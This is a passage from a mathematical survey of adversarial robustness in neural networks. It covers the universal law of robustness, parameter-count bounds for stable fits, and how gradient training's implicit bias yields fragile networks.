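Without an attack, the three penalized models scored 94.8% or 94.9%, about one point above ordinary training. They also did better than the alternatives against a second attack program, BERT-Attack. The penalty helped less consistently on a set of deliberately difficult reasoning questions. In the hardest round, it raised BERT's accuracy from 33.8% to 45.3%, slightly less than ALUM did, and lowered T5's from 46.0% to 44.3%.

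BERT's accuracy fell to 87.0% without an attack and 68.2% under TextFooler when the algorithm picked mostly early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that distances in early layers mostly reflect differences in wording, which have little to do with whether a review is positive.

The gains against the two attack programs are large, but the comparison is not entirely even. The penalized models and ALUM were trained for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary models for 20, so longer training may explain some of the gain over ordinary training. Training on altered reviews used only one round of attacks. For the penalty, the table shows results from the layer-sampling settings that gave the most robust models.

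TextFooler could query the model at most 300 times per review in these tests, so a more thorough search might also have found more errors. But Sun and colleagues suspect that some of TextFooler's changes alter a review's meaning, in which case a changed prediction would be correct.

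## How many parameters a stable fit needs

A stable approximator exists for every stable target, but it may have to be very large. Mądry and colleagues noticed early that size matters. When they trained image classifiers on perturbed inputs, adding parameters without changing anything else made the classifiers considerably more robust. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem that may explain this, the universal law of robustness. It concerns functions that fit noisy labels more closely than even the true rule does. If such a function has $p$ adjustable parameters and fits $n$ labels in $d$ dimensions, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

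$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters can be enough for the fit itself, but a fit whose slope stays bounded takes about $nd$.

### Why noise is hard to fit smoothly

No function has an average squared loss below the noise level, $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$, on new data, but a flexible function can get below it on the training sample by memorizing the noise. The law applies when the average loss on the sample is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon>0$.

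The theorem also assumes that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. As Wu, Huang and Zhang state it in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if every bounded $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ obeys

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big)\quad\text{for all }t\ge0.$$

Independent normal coordinates with variance $1/d$ satisfy isoperimetry with $c=1$, and these inputs have length about 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a 1-Lipschitz function is then within 0.06 of its average on more than 99% of inputs. A smooth function is therefore almost constant over the data, so it matches randomly varying labels poorly.

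The proof is easiest to follow if the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1 regardless of the input, so that $\sigma^2=1$. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2=1-\frac2n\sum_iy_if(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_if(x_i)^2,$$

so a loss of $1-\varepsilon$ or less requires the correlation $\frac1n\sum_iy_if(x_i)$ to be at least $\varepsilon/2$. For a perfect fit it has to be 1.

The function $f$ is the sum of its average and its deviation $g$ from that average. If $f$ stays between −1 and 1, the average contributes only about $1/\sqrt n$ to the correlation, because heads and tails nearly balance. The deviation has to supply the rest. By isoperimetry, $g(x_i)$ is typically no larger than about $L\sqrt{c/d}$, and the coin flip gives it a random sign, so the average of $n$ such terms has a standard deviation of at most about $L\sqrt{c/(nd)}$. With 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions and $L=c=1$,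 this is 0.00008. A perfect fit would require the average of these terms to be about $\sqrt{nd}$, or 12,400, standard deviations above zero.

That rules out any single function chosen before the labels are known. But training selects a function after the labels are known, and the best of $N$ candidates reaches about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations by chance. A perfect fit therefore requires $\log N$ to be at least about $nd/(2cL^2)$, which is 77 million in the example.

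The number of parameters limits $N$. Suppose that the parameters lie in a region of diameter $W$ and that moving them by $s$ changes the output by at most $Js$. A list of roughly $(WJ/\varepsilon)^p$ functions then contains a close neighbour of every function in the class, and a close neighbour has almost the same correlation with the labels. So $\log N$ is about $p\log(WJ/\varepsilon)$, and solving for $L$ gives a lower bound of the order of

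$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,p\,\log(WJ/\varepsilon)}}.$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ appears because a fit only slightly below the noise level needs less luck.

### Fifty thousand images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A simple network shows that this many parameters can also be enough. Suppose the inputs are random points on the unit sphere, and give each one its own ReLU unit:

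$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}2y_i\max\big(0,\;x_i\cdot x-\tfrac12\big).$$

At $x_i$, unit $i$ contributes exactly $y_i$, because $x_i\cdot x_i=1$. The largest inner product among the 1.25 billion pairs of inputs is about 0.11, so every other unit outputs zero there and the network fits the data exactly. The directions $x_i$ are so close to perpendicular that at most six units can be active at the same point, which keeps the slope below 7. The network has 153.7 million parameters, including biases and output weights.

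This agreement with $nd$ concerns the order of magnitude only. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with explicit constants:

$$L\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},\qquad Q=p\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{16}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of failure. For a perfect fit to coin flips in the example, this exceeds 1 only if $Q$ is below 586. But inputs with opposite labels are about 1.4 apart, so every perfect fit has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4 anyway. The explicit bound improves on that only for networks with fewer than 80 parameters. Peter did not optimize the constants, and the true threshold is probably far higher, but the theorem cannot be used to calculate how many parameters a particular network needs.

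The dimension is just as uncertain, because real photographs are not isoperimetric with $d=3072$ and $c=1$. Their overall brightness varies too much. If we scale photographs to a typical length of 1, we can measure brightness by the sum of the pixel values divided by $\sqrt d$, which is a 1-Lipschitz function. Isoperimetry would limit its standard deviation to 0.036, so nearly all photographs would be equally bright. If the standard deviation is 0.2 instead, $d/c$ can be at most 100, and $nd/c$ falls from 154 million to 5 million or less. The theorem allows mixtures, so bright and dark images could form separate groups, but each group would still have to be isoperimetric.

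Without isoperimetry, the factor $d$ disappears. For inputs in any bounded region and weights of limited size, Wu, Huang and Zhang prove a lower bound on the slope of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, which no longer forces a steep slope once $p$ exceeds $n$. They also prove a lower bound of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. This second bound arises because many points in a small space lie close together and some close pairs have different labels. For 50,000 inputs, $n^{1/d}$ is 224 in two dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions.

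### Two-layer networks with unlimited weights

Before the universal law, Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured a version of it for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so $\sqrt{nd/p}$ becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$, and a stable fit needs about one unit per label. With 16 units and 50,000 labels, the network would have roughly one parameter per label, and the slope would be about 56.

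The conjecture places no limit on the size of the weights, whereas Bubeck and Sellke allow them to grow only polynomially. Some limit is generally needed for a parameter count to be meaningful, because a single real number could store all 50,000 labels in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke also constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.

For two layers, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, a preprint from July, proves the conjecture up to one logarithm for every continuous piecewise-linear activation. In the case of ReLU, with inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, a network that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level satisfies

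$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c_0\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log\big(C_0(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

with high probability, for some constants $c_0$ and $C_0$. The weights do not appear in the bound.

The proof bounds the network's coefficients by using the places where the function bends. Each ReLU unit bends the function along one hyperplane, and units that share a hyperplane can be merged into one. At a point that lies on only one of these hyperplanes, crossing it changes the slope by exactly the merged unit's coefficient. Since an $L$-Lipschitz function has slopes between $-L$ and $L$, the coefficient is at most $2L$ in size. Two units with output weights of a million and minus a million can cancel completely only if they bend along the same hyperplane, and then merging removes them. If their hyperplanes are slightly apart, the function is steep in between. Every $L$-Lipschitz network of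 this kind can therefore be rewritten with bounded coefficients, and the argument about lucky candidates works with a list of functions instead of a list of weights.

An extra layer breaks this argument. The three-layer network

$$\max\big(0,\;|x|-M\max(0,-x)\big)$$

equals $\max(0,x)$ for every $M\ge1$, so $M$ can be as large as one likes without making the function any steeper. Smooth activations cause a similar problem even with two layers. The difference quotient in the proof of Leshno and colleagues has output weights of $1/h$, which grow without limit as $h$ shrinks, although the function itself approaches a gentle curve. For smooth activations, most of the conjecture remains open.

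Shmalo also proves a version of the bound that uses the number of distinct hyperplanes instead of the number of units, so duplicate units do not weaken it.

### Other losses and other data

Squared loss made the coin-flip calculation short, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to Bregman divergences, a family of losses of the form

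$$D_\phi(y,\hat y)=\phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\langle\nabla\phi(\hat y),\,y-\hat y\rangle$$

with a strictly convex function $\phi$. Taking $\phi(y)=\|y\|^2$ gives squared loss, and $\phi(y)=\sum_iy_i\log y_i$ gives cross-entropy. For all these losses, the best prediction is the mean label $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, and

$$D_\phi(y,f)=D_\phi(y,m)+D_\phi(m,f)-\langle y-m,\;\nabla\phi(f)-\nabla\phi(m)\rangle.$$

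On a large sample, the first term averages to about the noise level, and the second is never negative. For the loss to be $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, the inner product must therefore average at least about $\varepsilon$, so a transformed version of the prediction has to correlate with the label noise $y-m$. The proof then limits, as before, how well a smooth function can correlate with the noise by chance. With $K$ outputs, the lower bound is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd/p}/K$, up to a logarithm. For squared loss, Peter improves the factor $1/K$ to $1/\sqrt K$ and removes it if the noise is independent of the input.

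Peter also relaxes the assumptions on the data. If the inputs come from several groups with different constants $c$, the average constant can replace the worst one, as long as the sample is large enough to represent the groups fairly. The same $\sqrt{nd/p}$ rate holds for inputs that follow a stationary Markov chain, such as successive states of a physical process, and for distributions with exponential instead of Gaussian tails.

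The last two results hold only when $Q$ is at most a fixed multiple of $n$, which weakens them considerably. The limit is $61n$ for exponential tails and a much smaller multiple of $n$ for Markov chains. Within these limits, the lower bound on the slope is at least of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The theorems therefore show that a fit with a smaller slope needs $Q$ above a fixed multiple of $n$, but they do not cover values of $Q$ around $nd$. Peter proves that the theorem for exponential tails needs some restriction on $Q$, but not that 61 is the best constant.

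### Distance to the decision boundary

Classifiers need a measure other than the Lipschitz constant, because labels jump and scores have no fixed scale. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label, and call it class stability. They consider a finite class of classifiers and let $p$ be the logarithm of its size, which is proportional to the number of parameters if each has a fixed number of bits. If $p\ge n$ and a classifier's training error is at least $\varepsilon$ below the lowest true error rate in the class, then with high probability its stability is at most of the order of

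$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}}$$

when $d$ is large. Keeping the boundary at a fixed distance therefore takes about $nd$ parameters again. The result requires that the inputs form a path-connected space and that the region with label 1 is closed. Without these conditions, the bound is of the order of $p/(n\sqrt d)$, and the minimum for 50,000 images drops from 154 million to 2.8 million, ignoring constants.

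Many classifiers cannot be very stable, however many parameters they have. Suppose a classifier assigns each of two labels to half of the inputs. The distance to the region with the first label is a 1-Lipschitz function that equals 0 on half of the inputs, so isoperimetry keeps its average below $1.7\sqrt{c/d}$. The same bound holds for the second label, and the sum of the two limits the stability to $3.4\sqrt{c/d}$, or about 0.06 for $c=1$ and $d=3072$. Stability can be higher if the classifier gives almost every input the same label, or if the inputs are a mixture in which each class is a separate isoperimetric group. von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures, which are more realistic. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable, and stability rose with test accuracy.

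### Stability around the training inputs

One can also ask for much less than a small slope everywhere. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, require only that a ReLU network give the correct label throughout a ball around each of $n$ training inputs. Between the balls it may be as steep as necessary. The radius is a fraction $\rho$ of half the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels, so at $\rho=1$ the closest balls touch. For 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions, their bounds give the following numbers of parameters, without constants and logarithms:

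| Fraction $\rho$ | Some datasets need at least | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.0036 | 3,400 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |

A tiny amount of robustness therefore requires no extra parameters, but for larger balls the gap between the bounds is wide. The construction in the second row also allows an arbitrarily small error.

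The lower bound for large balls has a short proof. Let one class consist of a black image and the other of the $d$ images with a single white pixel of value 1. The distance between the classes is 1, so the balls have radius $\rho/2$. The output of a first layer with $m$ units depends only on the input's projection onto a subspace of dimension at most $m$. The projections of the $d$ pixel directions onto this subspace have squared lengths that add up to at most $m$, so at least one projection has length at most $\sqrt{m/d}$. If that is less than $\rho$, we can change the black image and the corresponding one-pixel image by less than $\rho/2$ each so that the first layer gives the same output for both, and the network then cannot classify both correctly. The width must therefore be at least $\rho^2d$. At $\rho=0.5$ that is 768 units with 3,072 weights each.

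The law of robustness constrains the product $p\log J$, which equals the parameter count $p$ up to a small factor only for networks that are not very deep. This is how the first row of the table can be consistent with the law even though it uses fewer than $n$ parameters to fit $n$ noisy labels. Apart from the 3,072 weights that any network needs to read its inputs, a few hundred parameters are enough in that row, because ReLU networks with about $\sqrt n$ parameters can fit any $n$ labels. Such networks have constant width and so about $\sqrt n$ layers. The constant $J$ can grow exponentially with depth, in which case $\log J$ is also of the order of $\sqrt n$ and $p\log J$ is of the order of $n$.

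### Correct answers on new inputs

A network can have a gentle slope and correctly label the inputs around its training data, yet still mislabel inputs elsewhere. The network with one unit per input fits its coin flips perfectly with a slope below 7, but it outputs 0 for almost every new input. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an $L$-Lipschitz function has average squared loss $\hat R$ on the sample, its worst-case loss there under perturbations of size $r$ is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+Lr)^2$. On new data, its loss is at least $\sigma^2$, even without perturbations. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$, $L=1$ and $r=0.1$, the worst-case loss is at most 0.09 on the sample, while the loss on new data is at least 0.25.

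*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that robustness can require a very large network even when labels are free of noise. If the classes are a distance $2\varepsilon$ apart, about $nd$ non-zero weights are enough for robust accuracy on the training sample against perturbations of less than $\varepsilon/2$. (Kim and colleagues also count weights that are zero, which is one reason their figure for $\rho=0.5$ is so much higher.) Robust accuracy on new inputs may require a network whose size grows exponentially with the dimension, even if a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly.

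The example uses a grid in which, for $\varepsilon=0.05$, each of the first $d-1$ coordinates takes one of ten values, giving $10^{d-1}$ points. Each point gets an arbitrary label, which the last coordinate encodes by being slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other. A classifier that reads only this coordinate is always right until a perturbation pushes the coordinate across 1/2. A robust classifier has to ignore the last coordinate and, because the labels are arbitrary, store the label of every grid point. The number of points that a ReLU network with $P$ parameters can label in every possible way is at most polynomial in $P$, so storing $10^{d-1}$ labels requires a number of parameters exponential in $d$. The argument still holds if the network may mislabel a small constant fraction of the points. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem requires about $10^{512}$ parameters,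 up to a constant factor.

This is consistent with both the law of robustness and the network of size $nd$ that is robust on its sample. The law is also a lower bound, and a task can have two lower bounds of very different size. The network of size $nd$ only has to be right near $n$ inputs. If the sample contained the whole grid, $n$ would be $10^{d-1}$, and $nd$ would be exponential in $d$ as well.

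Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power explains why real classifiers lose so much robust accuracy on new images. The theorem shows that some datasets have this problem, but photographs are unlikely to need as many parameters as the grid. People recognize slightly altered photographs, and no brain could store a table of that size. Images also have structure that the grid lacks. If the data lie on a well-behaved surface of dimension $k$, Li and colleagues prove that a size exponential in roughly $k$ is enough, up to a factor of $\log d$ in the exponent, and that some datasets require a size exponential in $k$. They cite work that reduces MNIST digits to about 10 dimensions. However, their result covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, so the smaller size gives no protection against attacks like the one on the black corner pixel.

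### Large networks that remain unstable

The law of robustness applies only to functions that fit below the noise level. If a smooth rule determines every label, a small network that computes this rule can be both accurate and stable. If training stops before the loss falls below $\sigma^2$, the law does not restrict the slope. Das and colleagues suspect that the largest language models may not fit their training text that closely, whereas von Berg and colleagues assume that they do. A model that is trained on most of its text only once has little chance to memorize the noise, which makes the first view more plausible.

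Having more than $nd$ parameters is not enough for stability either. Bombari and colleagues studied two simplified kinds of network in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023). In random-features models, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training sets only the output weights. By their measure of sensitivity, these models remained non-robust however many parameters they had. Neural tangent kernel models, which replace a network by its linear approximation around the starting weights, achieved the stability the law permits once $p$ was of order $nd$, provided the activation was an even function. Two models of the same size that both fit the data can therefore differ greatly in stability, depending on their architecture and on which of the possible fits training selects.

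## Which approximator training finds

A function class can contain a stable network that training never reaches. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about the universal approximation theorem in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Ordinary training does not require resistance to perturbations, so they concluded that the training procedure must be designed to produce it.

They also hypothesized that training tends to find nearly linear functions, which are fragile in high dimension. Designers choose units such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but many small input changes can add up to a large change in a linear score $w\cdot x$, as they did for the half-space of errors. If the $n$ weights have average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon mn$. The error rate of a linear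 classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25. Later work proved that on some simple problems, trained networks are fragile in much the same way, even though a robust network exists.

### Fragility before training

Some of the fragility exists before training, because networks usually start with random weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) recounts a series of proofs that small perturbations change the output's sign in random ReLU networks. The first proof covered networks whose layers shrink quickly, and later ones covered two-layer networks and many networks of constant depth. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the restrictions on width and allowed other activations. The perturbation follows the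 gradient of the output.

A rough calculation for two layers shows why this works. Let

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max(0,w_i\cdot x),$$

where each $a_i$ is 1 or −1 at random, the coordinates of $w_i$ are independent normal numbers with variance $1/d$, and the input has length $\sqrt d$. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Half of the units are active, and their weight vectors add up to a gradient whose length is also about 0.71. A step of length $|f|/\|\nabla f\|$ is then roughly enough to bring the output to zero, and for about 95% of inputs this is less than 2. In 3,072 dimensions, the input's length is 55.

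This result concerns only stability, because a random network has not learned to give correct answers. Vardi and colleagues caution that trained networks are not random, but training can leave some weights random. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if a pixel is 0 in every training image, the weights on it keep their random starting values unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights. In that case, an attacker who brightens such pixels is acting through untrained weights.

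### Small weights instead of large distances

To show that training itself can cause fragility, one needs a problem with a robust solution. Vardi and colleagues use $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so any two are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Let $d=3072$ and $m=1024$, let each input $x_j$ have a single non-zero coordinate, different for each $j$, and let half of the labels $y_j$ be 1 and half −1. The distance between two inputs is then 78.4. Three ReLU networks output exactly the right label at every training input:

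- one unit per input, with a bias: $\sum_j y_j\max(0,\,2x_j\cdot x/d-1)$;
- one unit per input, without a bias: $\sum_j y_j\max(0,\,x_j\cdot x/d)$;
- one unit per class, whose weight vector is the sum of that class's inputs divided by $d$.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The middle column gives the smallest sum of squares that rescaling each unit this way can achieve.

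| Network | Squared weights and biases, summed | Shortest perturbation that changes a label |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per input, with bias | 2,049 | 39.2 |
| One unit per input, no bias | 37 | 2.4 |
| One unit per class | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The network with biases has a robustness of 39.2, which is the greatest possible because it is half the distance between two inputs. Its biases keep each unit inactive unless the input is close to that unit's example, but they account for nearly all of the sum of squares. The network with one unit per class has the smallest sum of squares and is the least robust.

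Training favours small weights in the following sense. Under cross-entropy, the weights of a network that classifies every example correctly keep growing for as long as training continues. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and independently Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, determined the direction in which they grow. Their theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and networks such as these, whose output scales with a power of the weights. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is right, the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of the problem

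$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for all }i.$$

This maximizes the margin relative to the size of the weights, at least locally or to first order (a stationary point need not be a minimum). For a linear classifier without a bias, the score divided by $\|w\|$ is the distance to the decision boundary, so the smallest weights also give the greatest robustness. With a hidden layer, minimizing the weights can conflict with maximizing robustness, as the table shows.

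Vardi and colleagues prove that, for such data, the same small perturbation changes the sign of the network's output on every training input at any stationary point. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_iy_ix_i$, subtracted from inputs with label 1 and added to those with label −1. Its length is of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$ if neither class is rare. The result holds for up to about $d/3$ inputs if they are exactly perpendicular, and for fewer otherwise.

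The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each hidden unit's weight vector is a combination of training inputs. In units that push the network towards label 1, inputs with label 1 have positive coefficients and inputs with label −1 have negative ones. The signs are reversed in units that push towards −1. Moving an input in the direction $-\sum_iy_ix_i$ therefore lowers the pre-activation of every unit that pushes towards 1 and raises that of every unit that pushes towards −1, because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and their contributions hardly cancel.

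Because the perturbation depends on the training data but not on the network's width or starting weights, the same perturbation fools every such network. This fits the early finding that an altered image often fools several networks. Adding units does not improve robustness, although the law of robustness shows that having too few can reduce it.

In experiments with random inputs and labels, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest score, and one short perturbation changed the predicted labels of all of these. The result was almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 units. However, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, which ordinary training never approaches.

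### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from training inputs to new ones. The inputs form $k$ clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and every coordinate has added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$. Gradient flow converges to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly if it reaches a low enough loss and has slightly more than $k$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes this network's label for almost every input. A network with one unit per cluster withstands all perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

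The factor $\sqrt k$ can be understood through a linear classifier that adds up all the cluster centres, with their labels as signs. This classifier is sensitive to $k$ directions at once at every input, whereas the robust network responds only to the direction of the nearest cluster. Frei and colleagues show that trained ReLU networks are also sensitive to all $k$ directions, even though they are not linear.

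The theorem's conditions are demanding. In 3,072 dimensions with exactly perpendicular centres, they allow nine clusters if $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$. Then $\sqrt{d/k}$ is about 18, almost a quarter of the distance between clusters, so the perturbation is not small. With $\sigma=1$, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. The constants in the proof are probably pessimistic, since the experiments on training inputs show the effect at much smaller sizes.

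The lack of robustness comes from training a ReLU network with gradient flow, not from the data. When the noise is small, one of the simplest learning algorithms, which copies the label of the nearest training example, finds a robust solution. It is also right on almost all new inputs, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$.

### Averages of features

Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network is fragile but did not determine what it computes. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent step by step on data with perpendicular cluster centres, starting from small random weights and training only the first layer. Each hidden unit's weight vector converges to a weighted average of the cluster centres, with coefficients of nearly equal size, much as in the network with one unit per class.

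Their analysis covers a finite number of training steps, which matters because training can approach a stationary point of the margin problem extremely slowly. The gap can shrink only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Li, Pan and colleagues also found a remedy, which requires someone to supply finer labels. They prove that if the network is trained to identify the cluster instead of only the class, its hidden units learn individual cluster centres. Merging the clusters back into two classes then gives a classifier with a robustness radius of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible. For example, a network that has to name the animal in an image can't average over all animals, as it could if it only had to tell animals from vehicles. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also improved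 robustness without adversarial training.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured that ReLU networks learn averages, and they proposed a different remedy. They change the activation so that a hidden unit computes

$$\frac{\max(0,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$ this is ReLU. For $p>1$ and inputs of length 1, it is the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so a unit responds less to inputs that point in other directions.

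The power also changes what a unit learns. Early in training, while the weights are small, each cluster centre pulls a unit's direction towards itself with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. Suppose a unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two centres of its own class. With $p=1$ both pull equally, so the unit moves towards their average. With $p=2$ the pulls are in the same ratio as the cosines, so the unit's direction does not change. With $p=3$ the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, which is more uneven than that of the cosines, so the unit moves towards the nearer centre. The change in behaviour at $p=2$ explains why the theorem on this early phase distinguishes $p=1$ from $p\ge3$.

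For $K$ clusters with centres of length 1, the classifier built from averages fails at a radius of about $1/\sqrt K$, while the one built from individual centres remains robust up to about $\sqrt2/2$ (0.71) if the dimension is high enough. The two radii are equal for two clusters, but averaging lowers the radius to 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.10 for a hundred. Averaging therefore reduces robustness only when a class contains several clusters.

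Min and Vidal proved these radii for classifiers they wrote down by hand. They conjecture that training reaches those classifiers, and support this with a partial theory of the early phase and with experiments. In one experiment, with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the units aligned with class averages for $p=1$ and with individual cluster centres for $p=3$, and the network with $p=3$ was much more robust. Higher powers also made networks more robust at classifying MNIST digits as even or odd, although the units did not learn individual digits in that task.

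The cubed ReLU is not a polynomial, so by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, networks with this activation and biases are universal approximators, just like ordinary ReLU networks. The two classes are equally expressive, and their difference in robustness comes from which functions training finds in each.

### Architectures fixed before the data

A more sweeping claim appears in work by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*. They conclude that training with a fixed architecture yields networks that are inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist. Their theorem starts with a labelling rule from a certain infinite family and an arbitrarily small perturbation size $\epsilon$. For each such choice, there are distributions of inputs that cause trouble for every ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer. Given enough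 training and validation examples, the following holds with probability above $1-p$:

- Some network with the chosen architecture labels all the examples correctly.
- Every network with that architecture has an error of at least 1/2 within $\epsilon$ of at least $q$ of the examples, and a single perturbation of one or two coordinates reaches these errors.
- If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a network of a different size is right at every example and everywhere within $\epsilon$ of it.

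"Enough" means at least a constant times the larger of $p^{-3}$ and $(q\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1))^{3/2}$, where $N_i$ is the width of hidden layer $i$. For $q=1$, the second number is about 32,000 with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and about 32 trillion with three such layers.

The construction relies on labels that alternate along a line. In a simplified version, the label changes whenever the first coordinate crosses $1/2$, $1/3$, $1/4$ and so on. The second coordinate is a small $\delta$ for examples with label 1 and 0 for the others. A network that outputs $\max(0,x_2)/\delta$ classifies every example correctly, but a change of $\delta$ in the second coordinate removes this information about the label. Only the first coordinate then distinguishes the labels, and the slope of a fixed-size ReLU network's output can change only a limited number of times along a line. If the labels alternate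 enough times, the network must misclassify some examples.

The theorem therefore shows a limit on what a fixed-size class of networks contains, regardless of training. On these problems, the class that deep learning methods search contains no stable networks, although Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić write that the methods do not find the stable networks. A fixed-size class is not universal. The theorem no longer applies if the width can grow with the data, because a network with one hidden layer and two ReLU units for every change of label can compute the correct label from the first coordinate and stay constant around each example.

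The theorem also guarantees the larger network's stability only within a very small radius, $(Cn/p)^{-4}$, where $n$ is the number of training or validation examples, whichever is larger, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For $n=1000$, $p=0.1$ and $C=1$, the radius is $10^{-16}$, which is about the limit of double-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1 and too small a change for an image file with 256 brightness levels to represent.

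One part of the construction resembles practice. Real data also contain faint features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can erase, and a network can lower its average loss by using them.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

The second theorem of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić applies to randomized algorithms that can read each training input to any finite number of digits, but never exactly. It shows that for certain labelling rules, any architecture and any such algorithm, there are training sets for which a loss-minimizing network exists, but the algorithm fails to compute even that network's outputs on the training set. For any number below 1/2, there are training sets on which the probability of failure exceeds that number.

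On the same data, if $\delta$ is positive, however small, a network of the given size can match all labels, so the algorithm should return the labels themselves. If $\delta$ is exactly 0, every network of that size misses at least one label by 1/2 or more, and the correct outputs are different. An algorithm has to stop after reading finitely many digits of $\delta$, and if they are all zeros, it cannot tell the two cases apart. Guessing by coin toss succeeds half of the time, which is why the limit is 1/2.

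The barrier applies to measured quantities, which nobody knows exactly, but not to files that a computer stores exactly, because the algorithm can check whether $\delta$ is 0. The task is also stricter than most applications require. Someone who only wants good predictions can choose a larger network, for which the best outputs do not depend on whether $\delta$ is 0 or $10^{-100}$.

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that, for problems such as reconstructing an image from incomplete scanner measurements, whether an algorithm can compute a good network can depend on the accuracy required. For any whole number $K$ above 2, there are problems with good networks that no randomized training algorithm can compute to $K$ correct digits with a probability above 1/2. On the same problems, one algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits but needs an arbitrarily large amount of training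 data, and another achieves $K-2$ digits from a limited amount. They also gave conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks, and built such networks for image reconstruction.

### Instability that accuracy tests miss

In the first theorem of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, the stable network had a different size from the unstable ones. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) describes problems where stable and unstable networks have the same architecture and zero loss on all training and test data. These networks have $n$ inputs, at least $2n$ units in the first layer and a final step that turns the score into 0 or 1.

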